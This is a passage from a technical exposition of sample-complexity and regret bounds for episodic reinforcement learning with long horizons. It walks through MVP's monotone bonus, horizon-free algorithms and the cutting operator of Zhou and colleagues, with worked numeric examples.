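so it is enough for the bonus to cover the error of averaging V⋆ₕ₊₁ with P̂ instead of P. That error depends on the variance of V⋆ₕ₊₁, which the learner doesn't know, so UCBVI and EULER add an allowance for the difference between Vₕ₊₁ and V⋆ₕ₊₁.

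This allowance causes the trouble with long episodes because the plan includes it at every step, so up to H allowances add up. Keeping their total below ε requires planned values within about ε/H of the true ones, or 0.0001 when ε = 0.1 and H = 1,000. According to Zhang and colleagues (2020), the number of episodes needed to get that close grows at least linearly with H.

### Planning that is monotone in the next-step values

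MVP avoids the allowance by skipping the inequality above. Think of the whole planning update, bonus included, as a function U that takes next-step values V and returns action values. Suppose U has two properties:

- Optimism at the truth: U(V⋆ₕ₊₁) ≥ Q⋆ₕ.
- Monotonicity: if V ≥ V′ in every state, then U(V) ≥ U(V′).

If Vₕ₊₁ ≥ V⋆ₕ₊₁, it follows that

Qₕ = U(Vₕ₊₁) ≥ U(V⋆ₕ₊₁) ≥ Q⋆ₕ.

The induction then carries optimism from the last step back to the first, which gives the algorithm its name. The induction works however far Vₕ₊₁ is above V⋆ₕ₊₁, so the bonus doesn't have to account for the gap.

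The learner never has to compute U(V⋆ₕ₊₁), which appears only in the proof. Since V⋆ₕ₊₁ doesn't depend on the data, the empirical form of Bernstein's inequality applies to it directly. With high probability,

|Σ (P̂ − P) V⋆ₕ₊₁| ≤ 2√(v̂⋆ι/n) + 14ι/(3n),

where v̂⋆ is the variance of V⋆ₕ₊₁ under P̂. When V⋆ₕ₊₁ goes into the update, the bonus contains exactly this variance, so a large enough c₁ and c₃ guarantee the first property.

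### Why the constants matter

Monotonicity is harder to get. Raising the value of a next state always raises the average Σ P̂V, but it can lower the variance and therefore the bonus.

Suppose the agent has tried an action 1,000 times, reaching a state worth 0.6 on 990 tries and a state worth 0 on the other ten. With a bonus of 4√(v̂ι/n) and δ = 0.05, so that ι ≈ 3.69, the estimate is 0.594 + 0.0145 ≈ 0.609. Now suppose an optimistic plan raises the worthless state's value to 0.3. The average rises to 0.597, but the bonus falls to about 0.007 because the two outcomes are closer in value. The estimate drops to 0.604 even though no next-step value has fallen, so the first inequality in the chain above fails.

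The remedy is to put a floor under the bonus:

F(V) = Σ P̂V + max{ a√(v̂ι/n), a²ι/n }.

When the floor is the larger of the two, F rises with every V(s′) because the average does. When the variance part is larger, the slope of F with respect to V(s′) is

P̂(s′) × [1 + a(V(s′) − Σ P̂V)√(ι/(nv̂))].

The variance part is larger only if √(ι/(nv̂)) is at most 1/a. Values lie between 0 and 1, so V(s′) is at most 1 below the average. The second term in the bracket is therefore at least −1, and the slope is never negative. In the example with a = 4, the floor is 16ι/n ≈ 0.059, and raising the worthless state's value to 0.3 now increases the estimate from 0.653 to 0.656.

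This works because the floor is large enough relative to the square of the variance part's constant, a. If the floor were cι/n with c < a², the same calculation would no longer guarantee a non-negative slope. The floor also contributes little to the total, because terms of order 1/n add up to only a logarithm over all visits to a pair.

Zhang and colleagues take a = 20/3, so a² = 400/9. Their actual bonus adds the two parts instead of taking the larger, so the update itself need not be monotone. But the update is never below a function of the form F that has both properties, which is enough for the proof.

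The published constants are larger than this argument requires. The value c₁ = 460/9 is the sum of 20/3 and 400/9, but 20/3 alone would be enough. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the conditions to c₁ ≥ 4 and a floor constant of at least c₁² when the rewards are known. It also uses the same bonus for UCBVI, in place of that algorithm's original bonus.

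The difference is large in practice. Suppose a door opens 80% of the time, and the future is worth 1 if it opens and 0 if it jams. With the same ι as before, the bonus falls below 0.1 after about 159,000 visits with the original constants, and after about 1,900 with constants of 4 and 16. The theorem doesn't reflect this difference because the orders of growth are the same, so 460/9 shouldn't be read as a recommended setting.

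### From optimism to a sum of errors

Because the plan is optimistic, an episode's regret is at most the planned value V₁(s₁) minus the true value of the policy the agent plays. This difference can be expanded along the states the agent visits into two parts, chance and planning error. The chance part comes from next states and rewards being better or worse than average. The returns' deviations from their means add up to only about √(Kι) over K episodes, and the next-state deviations depend on the same sum of variances as the planning error.

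The planning error at one step is Qₕ(s, a) − r(s, a) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′), the amount by which the plan overstates the action's value given its own next-step values. Zhang and colleagues show that it is at most of order

√(vι/n) + √(Swι/n) + √(r̂ι/n) + Sι/n,

where v is the variance of Vₕ₊₁ under the true dynamics and w is the variance of the gap Vₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁.

The factor S next to w appears because the gap depends on the data, so the proof has to bound the error in each of the S next-state probabilities separately. MVP's analysis still compares Vₕ₊₁ with V⋆ₕ₊₁, but the bonus no longer includes this comparison, and the proof requires only the total gap over all steps.

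As in the proof for UCBVI, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the variances from the inverse counts. The remaining steps bound the sum of inverse counts and the two sums of variances.

### The sum of inverse counts

Between two updates, the recorded count n stays fixed while the agent keeps visiting the pair. If n = 64, the agent can make 64 more visits before the count reaches 128. Each visit adds 1/64 to the sum, so together they add 1, as do the visits in every other complete doubling. The count cannot exceed KH, so it passes at most log₂(KH) + 1 powers of two. Each pair therefore contributes about log₂(KH), and all SA pairs together contribute about SA log₂(KH).

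A state-action pair contributes most to the sum when the agent visits it at every step, as in the version of the prize room that the agent never leaves. The table gives the sum for 1,000 episodes, as if MVP used each new count immediately.

| Episode length H | Visits to the pair | Sum of 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 20.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 trillion | 40.8 |

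Making the episodes a thousand times longer adds only ten to the sum, because the additional visits come when the pair is already familiar.

However, MVP uses new counts only when it replans after an episode ends, and a count can double many times during a long episode. In the first episode with H = 1,000, the plan treats the pair as new on all 1,000 visits, which would contribute 1,000 to the sum instead of about 11.

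Zhang and colleagues deal with this by ignoring the rest of an episode after its first doubling. An episode's regret is at most 1, so this adds at most 1 to the total regret for each episode that contains a doubling, and at most SA(log₂(KH) + 1) episodes do. In the row for H = 1,000, doublings occur in only 11 of the 1,000 episodes. This step requires the total reward to be capped at 1, because a single badly planned episode could otherwise add as much as H to the regret.

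### The sum of variances, one power at a time

The total-variance identity limits the variance of a policy's own values over an episode. It doesn't apply directly to v, because the planned values are optimistic and need not be the values of any policy in the true environment. Proofs for earlier algorithms dealt with this by comparing the planned values with the policy's true values separately at every step. In Chen and colleagues' version for UCBVI, the total gap at each of the H steps can be as large as the bound on the whole regret, so summing over the steps introduces a factor of H.

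Zhang and colleagues work with the squares of the planned values instead. The variance at step h is Σ P(Vₕ₊₁)² − (Σ PVₕ₊₁)². Adding and subtracting the square of the value at the state the agent actually reaches, and summing over the episode, gives

Σ v = Σ [Σ P(Vₕ₊₁)² − Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁)²] + Σ [Vₕ(sₕ)² − (Σ PVₕ₊₁)²] − V₁(s₁)²,

where the outer sums run over the steps.

The second sum is small. For numbers x and y between 0 and 1, x² − y² is at most 2(x − y) if x is larger and at most 0 otherwise. The difference Vₕ(sₕ) − Σ PVₕ₊₁ is at most the reward at step h plus the planning error. An episode's rewards total at most 1, so over K episodes the second sum is at most 2K plus twice the total planning error.

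The first sum is pure chance. Each bracket is the average of a squared value minus the squared value that occurred, so it has mean zero. Call its total over all episodes F₁. Freedman's inequality, a version of Bernstein's for sequences in which each term may depend on earlier ones, bounds F₁ by roughly the square root of the total variance of V². Expanding that variance in the same way produces a sum F₂ of fourth powers, then F₃ of eighth powers, and so on:

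Fₘ ≤ 2√(2ι(Fₘ₊₁ + 2ᵐ⁺¹K′)) + 6ι.

K′ is K plus the total planning error and the number of episodes that contain a doubling.

The recursion needs a starting point, but a very crude one will do. No Fₘ can exceed KH, because it has KH terms of at most 1. Take K = 1,000 and H = 1,000,000, keep ι ≈ 3.69, and leave out the planning error and the doublings, so that K′ = 1,000. Starting from the trivial bound F₅ ≤ 1 billion, the recursion gives

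- F₄ ≤ 172,000
- F₃ ≤ 2,400
- F₂ ≤ 575
- F₁ ≤ 390.

The total variance is then at most 2,000 + 390, or about 2.4 per episode, even though each episode has a million steps. The general proof continues for about log₂(KH) powers, but each square root shrinks a large starting value so quickly that five powers are enough here. The argument never carries an error from step h + 1 to step h, so errors don't accumulate over the episode.

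Zhang and colleagues (2022) later replaced the recursion with a bound on the variance of a product of two random variables, which also simplifies the proof for MVP. In the most relevant special case, the variance of the square of a variable between 0 and 1 is at most four times the variance of the variable itself. F₁ is therefore at most of the order of the square root of the sum to be bounded, and one can solve for that sum directly.

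The same argument bounds the sum of w, the variance of the gap Vₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁. The rewards in the two functions cancel, so the term 2K disappears. The bound is then about twice the total planning error plus logarithmic terms and the number of episodes that contain a doubling.

### Putting the bound together

Write X for the total planning error and L for the product ι log₂(KH). Leaving out constants, the pieces combine to

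X ≤ √(SAL(K + X)) + √(S²AL·X) + S²AL.

X appears on both sides, but only under a square root on the right. Since √(bX) is at most b/2 + X/2, half of X can move to the left-hand side, which leaves X of order √(SAKL) + S²AL. The regret has the same order. Ignoring logarithms, Zhang and colleagues (2020) thus proved that for every K

Regret(K) ≤ √(SAK) + S²A,

and that MVP finds an ε-optimal policy in SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes.

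For the corridor at ε = 0.1, this is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 episodes before constants and logarithms. Multiplying by (ln H)² gives about 72,000 for H = 1,000 and 290,000 for H = 1,000,000. EULER's figure at H = 1,000 was 7.6 billion. The comparison table in Zhang and colleagues' paper lists a smaller burn-in term for EULER that grows like H^1.5, but that still amounts to more than 7 million episodes.

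The burn-in term S²A no longer contains a power of H, but it still matters when there are many states. For S = 10 and A = 5, the leading term is √(50K) and the burn-in term is 500. The burn-in term is larger until K = S³A = 5,000 episodes, where the two are equal. The bound is smaller than the trivial limit of K only after about 690 episodes. In the PAC version, the two terms are equal at ε = 1/S = 0.1, where each contributes 5,000 episodes.

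The logarithmic factors make the crossover come considerably later. The factor L multiplies the burn-in term but appears under the square root in the leading term, so the two terms are equal at K = S³AL. The proof must also divide the failure probability δ among all the events it relies on, which makes ι larger. With δ = 0.05 and H = 1,000, L is about 720 and the crossover comes at about 3.6 million episodes. With H = 1,000,000, it comes at about 6.3 million. Making episodes 1,000 times longer therefore less than doubles the crossover point, but the bound matches the one-step benchmark only after far more than S³A episodes.

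The S² arises because the proof treats all S next-state probabilities separately when it bounds the error in averaging the gap Vₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes the burn-in term entirely for dynamics that change from step to step, using a modified MVP. In that setting, the estimate P̂ for step h uses only data from step h, while Vₕ₊₁ uses only data from later steps, so the two are independent once the visit counts are fixed. The proof must then cover every possible history of counts, but the doubling rule keeps the number of histories manageable because each estimate changes at most about log₂K times.

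This separation is unavailable when all steps share one transition table, because the same observations then determine both P̂ and Vₕ₊₁. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed removing the burn-in term for time-homogeneous problems as an open question.

Nobody has proved a lower bound specific to UCBVI, so its large burn-in term may reflect the available proofs rather than the algorithm's behaviour. MVP's better guarantee therefore doesn't show that UCBVI needs more episodes than MVP.

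### Why a logarithm remains

Apart from the recursion over powers, which is avoidable, two features of the proof leave a logarithm of H in the leading term. One is the sum of inverse counts, which Zhou and colleagues note can be as large as log H because an agent can visit the same pair about H times in one episode. More careful arithmetic therefore won't remove this logarithm unless the agent already has enough data on that pair.

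The other is the number of value functions. The optimal values change with the number of steps left, so a single estimate P̂(· | s, a) has to give accurate averages for up to H different functions. To make all H averages reliable at once, the proof allows each a failure probability of only δ/H. This replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2H/δ). For δ = 0.05, ln(2H/δ) rises from 10.6 to 17.5 as H goes from a thousand to a million.

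These logarithms appear in an upper bound, so they do not show that an agent must lose more in longer episodes. A longer episode adds visits faster than it adds uncertainty. In the proof, the nth visit to a state-action pair contributes a term of about 1/n, and the sum of these terms over up to KH visits grows like log(KH).

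## Can the logarithm be removed too?

MVP's regret bound still contains log H, so it is uninformative when H is as large as 2ᴷ. In 2021, Li and colleagues proved a bound on the number of episodes that doesn't contain H. Wang and colleagues had conjectured that some power of log H was necessary. The new proof compares the probabilities of whole trajectories (complete records of the states and actions in an episode) instead of carrying errors backwards through the Bellman equations.

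### Errors that cancel along a trajectory

Suppose first that the learner has a simulator and can sample any state-action pair. The algorithm draws a number of samples proportional to H from every pair, estimates the transition probabilities and rewards by averaging, and returns the best policy for the estimated model. The new part is the proof that this policy is good.

Suppose a pair has two equally likely next states and the agent uses it 10,000 times in an episode. With 10,000 samples, the learner's estimate of each probability is typically off by about 0.005, so the estimates might be 0.505 and 0.495. The simulation lemma multiplies this error by the number of uses and gives a bound of about 50, which is useless because values lie between 0 and 1.

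Now consider a trajectory in which each next state occurs 5,000 times. The learned model overstates the probability of the first outcome by a factor of 1.01 each time, and 1.01^5000 is about 4 × 10²¹. It understates the second by a factor of 0.99 each time, and 0.99^5000 is about 1.5 × 10⁻²². Together they give

1.01^5000 × 0.99^5000 = (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 0.61.

Two very large errors cancel almost completely because the estimated probabilities must add up to 1. If the learner overestimates the probability of one outcome, it must underestimate the probability of the other by the same amount.

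Most trajectories are less balanced than this one. The count of the first outcome typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, and a split of 5,050 to 4,950 raises the ratio from 0.61 to 1.65. More data brings the ratio closer to 1. With a million samples, the typical error falls to 0.0005, and the ratio is between 0.90 and 1.10 whenever the count is within 50 of 5,000.

If the agent instead uses the pair a million times and the learner has 100 million samples, the typical error is ten times smaller and the typical imbalance ten times larger, so the ratios stay the same. In both cases the learner has 100 samples for each use of the pair, so the number of batches of H samples doesn't have to grow with H.

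The learned model's probabilities are still far off for some trajectories. With 10,000 samples, it overestimates the probability of a 6,000 to 4,000 split by a factor of about 300 million, but such a split practically never happens. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality to discard these trajectories. It also discards trajectories that contain a transition with a probability far below 1/H. The learner has too little data to estimate such transitions, but few episodes contain them. Since no return exceeds 1, discarding trajectories with a total probability of p changes a policy's value by at most p.

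A policy's value is the average return over its trajectories, so the value computed from the learned model is nearly right. This requires accurate estimates of only S²A transition probabilities, and the result covers every policy at once, including those that depend on the step number. MVP's proof had to cover up to H different value functions separately, which was one way log H entered the bound.

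### Why a repeatable reward must be small

Errors in the estimated rewards can add up too. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and the agent can take it at every step. After H samples, the estimate of its average reward is off by about 1/√H, and over H steps this error adds up to about √H.

The cap on total reward rules this case out. If any policy has a chance of using the same action in the same state twice in one episode, then, as Li and colleagues show, the reward for it is at most 2S/H. The argument is short:

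- If the agent can return to the pair, a loop leads from the pair back to itself, and removing any smaller loops inside it leaves at most S steps.
- An agent that keeps repeating the loop's actions may, with enough luck, go round it until the episode ends and collect the reward at least H/(2S) times.
- The total may not exceed 1 even then, so each reward is at most 2S/H.

In the corridor, the prize can pay 1 because the agent can collect it only once. A correct door can jam repeatedly, so if H = 1,000 it can pay at most 0.01 per attempt. The error in estimating such a small reward from n samples is of order S/(H√n), which adds up to at most S/√n over the whole episode. A larger reward comes at most once, so its error counts only once.

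### Collecting data with stationary policies

Without a simulator, the agent has to reach a state before it can collect data there. An episode still yields H observations, but they may all come from states that don't matter. For each state-action pair, the agent needs an amount of data comparable to the number of visits some policy could make to it.

Playing every policy would provide this data, but there are A^(SH) deterministic policies. Only A^S of them are stationary, which is 32 in the corridor for any H.

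However, the best stationary policy can be far from optimal. In the two-state example at the beginning, a deterministic stationary policy earns 1, while the best policy earns almost 2 by leaving the first state only at the last step. A random stationary policy can do a little better than a deterministic one. If the agent leaves with probability c/H at each step of a long episode, it earns about (1 − e⁻ᶜ)(1 + 1/c), which is at most about 1.30.

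Li and colleagues therefore use stationary policies only to collect data. If a policy visits a state-action pair less often than the best policy by some constant factor, the agent can make up for it by playing more episodes. They prove that some stationary policy always achieves at least 1/(128 S^(8S)) of the best policy's value, a tiny fraction that doesn't depend on H. If each visit to a pair counts as a reward of 1, the value is the expected number of visits, so the same bound applies to visits.

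The proof compares the episode with a discounted problem, which never ends but in which a reward after h steps counts only γʰ as much, for some γ below 1. There is no last step to prepare for, so the future looks the same at every step and some stationary policy is optimal. The authors choose γ = 1 − ln(8S^(4S))/H, or about 0.966 for five states and H = 1,000. The comparison has three steps:

1. The best policy for H steps keeps at least γ^H of its value under discounting, and γ^H is at least 1/(64 S^(8S)).
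2. The best stationary policy for the discounted problem does at least as well there.
3. The discounted value of any stationary policy is at most twice its value over H steps.

The third step relies on time-homogeneous dynamics, under which an agent following a stationary policy moves between states with the same probabilities at every step. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the expected number of visits to a state by at most 4S^(4S), because any long path to the state contains loops, and removing them leaves a short path that is at least as likely. With this choice of γ, discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the additional visits can increase them.

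A high expected number of visits is not quite enough. Suppose a policy visits a pair H times in an episode with probability 1/√H and otherwise never visits it. It averages √H visits per episode, but the agent needs about √H episodes to see even one, which would bring back the dependence on H.

The algorithm avoids this by using two stationary policies in each episode. The agent follows one until it first visits the target pair and the other from then on. Each later visit restarts the same random process under the second policy, so the times between visits are independent and the number of visits is unlikely to fall far below its average. The agent doesn't know which two policies to use, so it tries all A^(2S) combinations for each target pair. In the corridor, one round takes 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 episodes.

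### Planning for the worst plausible model

The amount of data on each pair now matches the number of visits that policies can make in the true environment. But a policy may visit a pair much more often in the estimated model, and there may be too little data to support the policy's value in that model.

Li and colleagues deal with this through pessimism. They calculate each policy's lowest value among all models consistent with the data, and choose the policy whose lowest value is highest. They don't need optimism, which MVP uses to make the agent explore, because the exploration is already complete.

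A policy's lowest value across the plausible models can't be far below its true value, because the trajectories that account for most of the true value have nearly the same probability in every plausible model, and other trajectories can only add reward. It also can't be far above the true value, because the true transition probabilities are among the plausible ones. The same data therefore give an accurate value for every policy, which is more than the agent needs to find a good policy.

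The full algorithm needs (SA)^O(S) · log(1/δ)/ε⁵ episodes, which doesn't depend on H but is too many for practical use. The exponent O(S) comes from the number of stationary policies and the small fraction of visits they guarantee. For the corridor with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the published constants give about 10¹⁴⁸ episodes, whether H is a thousand or a million. MVP's figure of 1,500 × (ln H)² episodes, which leaves out constants, reaches that size only when H has about 10⁷² digits.

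With a simulator, the corresponding bound is of order S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches, which is polynomial in S. Exploration is therefore what makes the cost exponential.

### Starting with enough samples

Li and colleagues doubted that MVP's approach could remove every logarithm of H. A year later, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed them all by adding a separate exploration stage to the start of an optimistic algorithm.

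They trace log H to the recursion over powers of the value function, which can be avoided, and to the sum of inverse visit counts, which can grow like log(KH) if the agent starts without data.

Let U(s, a) be the largest expected number of visits that any policy can make to the pair (s, a) in one episode. By Markov's inequality, the agent visits the pair at most KU(s, a)/δ times in K episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the agent starts with U(s, a)/c samples of the pair, the pair's count can then grow by a factor of at most about cK/δ. The pair's contribution to the sum is therefore about log(cK/δ), which doesn't contain H.

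Suppose again that the agent visits a pair at every step for 1,000 episodes, and that the pair starts with one episode's worth of data. If H is a million, the pair's count grows from a million to a billion. If H is a billion, it grows from a billion to a trillion. In each case the count doubles about ten times. The initial data can also be sparse, because c appears only inside the logarithm. Even if c is exponential in S, it adds only a polynomial in S to the bound.

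Covering H different value functions also becomes unnecessary. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability and plans with the most favourable ones. If all S²A ranges contain the true probabilities, the plan is optimistic at every step, however many steps there are. This is less statistically efficient than MVP's bonus, which only has to cover the error in an average over next states.

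### Reaching a state, then staying near it

The remaining problem is to collect the initial samples without trying exponentially many policies. Zhang and colleagues split each exploration episode into two phases. In the first, which takes up (S + 1)/(S + 2) of the steps (about 857 out of 1,000 for the corridor's five states), the agent plans optimistically to reach any pair for which it still lacks data. In the second, it tries to use that pair as often as possible.

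Zhang and colleagues prove that ending the first phase early lowers the best achievable probability of reaching the target by a factor of at most S², which is 25 in the corridor. The corresponding factor in Li and colleagues' earlier proof is 4S^(4S), or about 4 × 10¹⁴ for five states. Both proofs rely on counting paths, but Li and colleagues compare a path with another half as long, while the two lengths in Zhang and colleagues' proof differ by only a fraction 1/(S + 2).

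The agent may never reach some pairs, but it can ignore them without losing much reward. Suppose K is a million and, leaving out factors of S, A and logarithms, the exploration stage lasts √K = 1,000 episodes. If no policy reaches a pair more than once in a thousand episodes on average, then ignoring that pair loses at most 1,000 in reward over the whole run, which is again √K.

In the second phase the agent starts at the target state, and stationary policies do much better at this narrower task. The best policy of any kind makes at most 6k times as many expected visits in kd steps as the best stationary policy makes in d steps. With k = S + 2, this bound is a factor of 42 in the corridor, compared with about 10³⁰ under the general guarantee. Because the times between visits are independent, the number of visits in an episode is at least a quarter of its expectation with probability at least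 1/2.

To choose a stationary policy without trying every one, the agent needs a rough model of the environment. If every transition probability in the model is correct to within a factor of e^x, a stationary policy's expected number of visits to a state is off by at most a factor of e^(4Sx), where S is the number of states. This holds for any number of steps. With five states and x = 0.05, the factor is about 2.7. To see why H needn't matter, suppose an agent leaves a state with probability q at each step and never returns. It makes about 1/q visits to that state in a long episode, so a 5% error in q changes the expected number of visits by about 5%.

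Very rare transitions need separate treatment, because the agent can't estimate a probability such as 1/(KH) to within any fixed factor. The agent treats a transition as known only after 256S² ln(1/δ) observations, or about 19,000 for the corridor with δ = 0.05. Until then, its model redirects that transition to an artificial dead state. The agent first explores any pair that it has visited too rarely and that could reveal more about these unknown transitions. If no such pair exists, the chance of meeting an unknown transition is small enough to ignore while the agent collects data on its target.

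Finding the best stationary policy for a fixed number of steps may itself be computationally hard. The algorithm solves a discounted problem instead, which it can do efficiently, and accepts a somewhat worse policy. The result was the first polynomial-time algorithm with a regret bound that doesn't depend on H:

Regret(K) ≤ √(S⁹A³K), ignoring logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ.

The exploration stage alone lasts on the order of √(S⁹A³K) episodes, and each can lose up to 1, which is enough to explain the large powers of S and A in the bound. In the corridor, √(S⁹A³) is about 3,950, compared with about 3.2 for √(SA). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below K only when K exceeds about 16 million episodes.

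### Fewer episodes and noisier rewards

If only the final policy matters, the agent can explore more cheaply. Li and Yang (2023), in *Horizon-Free Learning for Markov Decision Processes and Games*, reduced the number of episodes to

S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε, ignoring logarithms.

Their algorithm begins with Zhang and colleagues' exploration stage, but runs it for about S⁹A³/ε episodes. This is enough to find all the important pairs, because the agent can ignore the rest as long as no policy has more than about an ε chance of meeting any of them. The algorithm redirects the ignored pairs to a dead state with no reward, which changes any policy's value by at most about ε. It then needs S²A/ε² episodes to learn a good policy for the simplified problem.

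In the corridor with ε = 0.1, exploration takes about 156 million episodes and the second stage only 5,000. The exploration term is the larger of the two unless ε is below 1/(S⁷A²), about 1/300,000 here. With a simulator, exploration needs only one batch of H samples per pair, so the total is of order S²A/ε² batches.

The table compares these guarantees for the corridor at ε = 0.1. Only the value for Li and colleagues includes constants and the logarithm of 1/δ. The value for MVP includes a factor of (ln H)².

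| Result | Episodes needed | H = 1,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVP (2020) | (SA/ε² + S²A/ε)(ln H)² | 72,000 | 290,000 |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | 10¹⁴⁸ | 10¹⁴⁸ |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | S⁹A³/ε² | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Li and Yang (2023) | S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε | 156 million | 156 million |

By the same rough calculation, Li and Yang's bound is smaller than MVP's only when H exceeds about 10¹⁴⁰. MVP therefore has the better guarantee for episodes of any length an agent could play, even though its bound contains log H.

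Li and Yang also weaken the assumption about rewards. A bound on total reward has to hold in every possible episode, so even a little measurement noise can violate it. They allow negative rewards and require only that no single reward exceeds 1 in size and that, from every state the agent can reach, the sizes of the remaining rewards add up to at most 1 in expectation.

One of their examples is a survival game. At each step, the player can take an action that gives a reward of 1/2 and then kills the player with probability 1/2. The expected total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1. But if the game allows at least three steps, the player has a 1/4 chance of collecting more than 1, and could collect as much as H/2. Under the strict cap, the reward for each action would have to shrink in proportion to 1/H, and an error of ε would shrink by the same factor.

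The total-variance argument still works after this change. Since the expected future reward is at most 1 from every reachable state, the expected square of the return is at most 1 + 2 = 3, even though a single return can be as large as H/2. Earlier proofs also had to control how far the collected rewards strayed from their expectations, and they used the strict cap to do so. Li and Yang avoid that step by bounding the expected regret over all possible histories.

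In exchange, a single run is guaranteed to produce a good policy only with probability 1/2. The algorithm raises this probability by repeating the procedure about log(2/δ) times and keeping the best policy. The same method works for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the second player has B actions, S²AB/ε² + S⁹A³B³/ε episodes are enough to find a pair of strategies close to equilibrium.

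These savings apply to the number of episodes needed to find a good policy, but not to regret, the reward lost while learning. The 2022 regret bound had a factor of √(S⁹A³), far larger than the √(SA) for a contextual bandit. Zhou and colleagues proved an asymptotically optimal regret bound without H only in 2026.

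## Is learning over long episodes then as cheap as a contextual bandit problem?

In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved the first regret bound that contains no H and has the same leading term as a contextual bandit. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm's regret is of order

√(SAK) × ln(SAK/δ) + S⁸A³ × (ln(SAK/δ))².

The earlier bound without H, from 2022, had a leading term of √(S⁹A³K). For fixed S and A, the new bound matches the one-step benchmark up to logarithms as K grows, whatever the episode length. However, the burn-in term is so large that the bounds match only after a very large number of episodes.

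### One estimate for H value functions

Collecting initial samples, as the 2022 algorithm does, keeps the sum of inverse counts from depending on H. That leaves the other source of MVP's logarithm, which is that a single estimate P̂(· | s, a) must give accurate averages for H different value functions. This would be a problem even if the agent knew the optimal values V⋆₁, …, V⋆_H. With n samples and a variance of v, the error is of order √(vB/n), where B depends on how many averages have to be accurate at once. After the Cauchy–Schwarz step, the leading term of the regret contains a factor of √B.

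MVP's proof uses a union bound, dividing the failure probability among the H functions, which gives B = ln(H/δ). The 2022 method bounds each of the S next-state probabilities separately and gives B = S + ln(1/δ), which by itself would raise the leading term to about √(S²AK). Using whichever method gives the smaller B still leaves an extra factor of ln H or S inside the square root.

### Rounding values that only fall

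Across the H value functions, a state's optimal value never rises as the remaining time shrinks. If we round every value down to a multiple of a small number g, then from one step to the next, either all the rounded values stay the same or at least one falls by g or more. Each of the S values can fall at most 1/g times, so there are at most 1 + S/g different rounded functions, however large H is.

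The corridor with H = 1,000 has 1,000 different value functions. Rounding with g = 0.1 leaves only six. With six or more steps left, the values of the three rooms with doors all round to 0.9, while the value of the prize room stays at 1 and that of the outside at 0.

One could then take a union bound over the rounded functions and treat the small remainders one state at a time, but plain rounding can create variance. Zhou and colleagues give an example with S equally likely next states, half worth slightly less than g and half slightly more. If g = 0.1 and the values are 0.099 and 0.101, the variance is 0.000001. Rounding down turns them into 0 and 0.1, and the variance becomes 0.0025, 2,500 times as large. The total-variance identity limits the variance of the true values over an episode, but not the variance that rounding might add at each of the H steps.

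### Cutting instead of rounding

Zhou and colleagues therefore treat values near the average differently from values far from it. Their cutting operator first rounds the average next-state value to a multiple of g. It then splits the value function into two parts:

- The cut part is zero for next states whose rounded value is within 2g of the average. For the others, it is roughly the distance by which the value lies outside that band, in multiples of g.
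- The residual is what remains after subtracting the cut part. It is always within 3g of the rounded average.

In the example above, both values are close to the average, so the cut part is zero and the variance stays at one millionth. The values are far apart in the corridor's third room with two steps left. The correct door opens with probability 0.8, leading to a future worth 1, and otherwise jams, leading to a future worth 0. With g = 0.01, the cut part is 0.18 and the residual 0.82 if the door opens, and they are −0.77 and 0.77 if it jams. The cut part has a variance of 0.144, close to the original 0.16, while the residual's variance is only 0.0004.

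The proof can now use each of the two earlier methods where it loosens the bound only slightly. The rounded value function and the rounded average determine the cut part, so there are at most 4S/g² possible cut parts over all steps and all probability estimates. Zhou and colleagues choose g = 1/S², which gives at most 400,000 cut parts for S = 10, and a union bound over them contributes only the logarithm of that number, about 13. The residual requires the method that introduces a factor of S, but the residual's variance is small. It is at most the clipped variance, which is calculated like the ordinary variance except that no squared deviation counts for more than (5g)².

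The algorithm's bonus has a term for each part:

b(V) = 3√(vι/n) + 5√(Suι/n) + 20Sι/n,

where v is the variance of V under P̂, u is the clipped variance and ι = ln(1/δ). The middle term is the main addition to MVP's bonus.

MVP's proof of optimism relied on monotonicity, which is hard to preserve here because a tiny change in a value can move it across the edge of the band. Zhou and colleagues settle for a weaker property. The agent plans with 100 times the bonus, and if V ≥ V′ in every state, then

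Σ P̂V + 100b(V) ≥ Σ P̂V′ + b(V′).

This holds because b(V′) exceeds b(V) by at most Σ P̂(V − V′) + 268Sι/n. The extra 99 copies of the bonus contain at least 1,980Sι/n, which covers the 268Sι/n term. Setting V′ = V⋆ₕ₊₁ then proves optimism by backward induction over the steps of the episode, as in MVP.

### Why the value cannot keep moving

The residual is affordable only if the clipped variances have a small total over an episode. Here the proof needs a bound on total deviation, the expected sum over all steps of

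|V⋆ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − Σ P(s′ | sₕ, aₕ) V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′)|.

The total deviation adds up how far the value of each new state lies from what the agent could expect one step earlier. It can grow with H even when the total variance is at most 1/4. If the value moved up or down by 1/(2√H) at every step, the total variance would be 1/4, but the total deviation would be √H/2, or 500 for a million steps. Zhou and colleagues prove that in a time-homogeneous problem the total deviation is at most 2S, for every policy and every H.

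They use a potential function, a quantity that starts at no more than 2S and falls at each step by at least the expected deviation:

Φₕ(s) = 2 Σ min{V⋆ₕ(s), V⋆ₕ(u)}, summed over all states u.

For a fixed state s and action a, let E denote the average over the next state s′, and let M = E[V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′)]. The argument has four steps.

1. Values fall over time, so replacing V⋆ₕ₊₁(u) by V⋆ₕ(u) inside Φₕ₊₁(s′) can only increase it. It is enough to show that the potential falls sufficiently even after this replacement.
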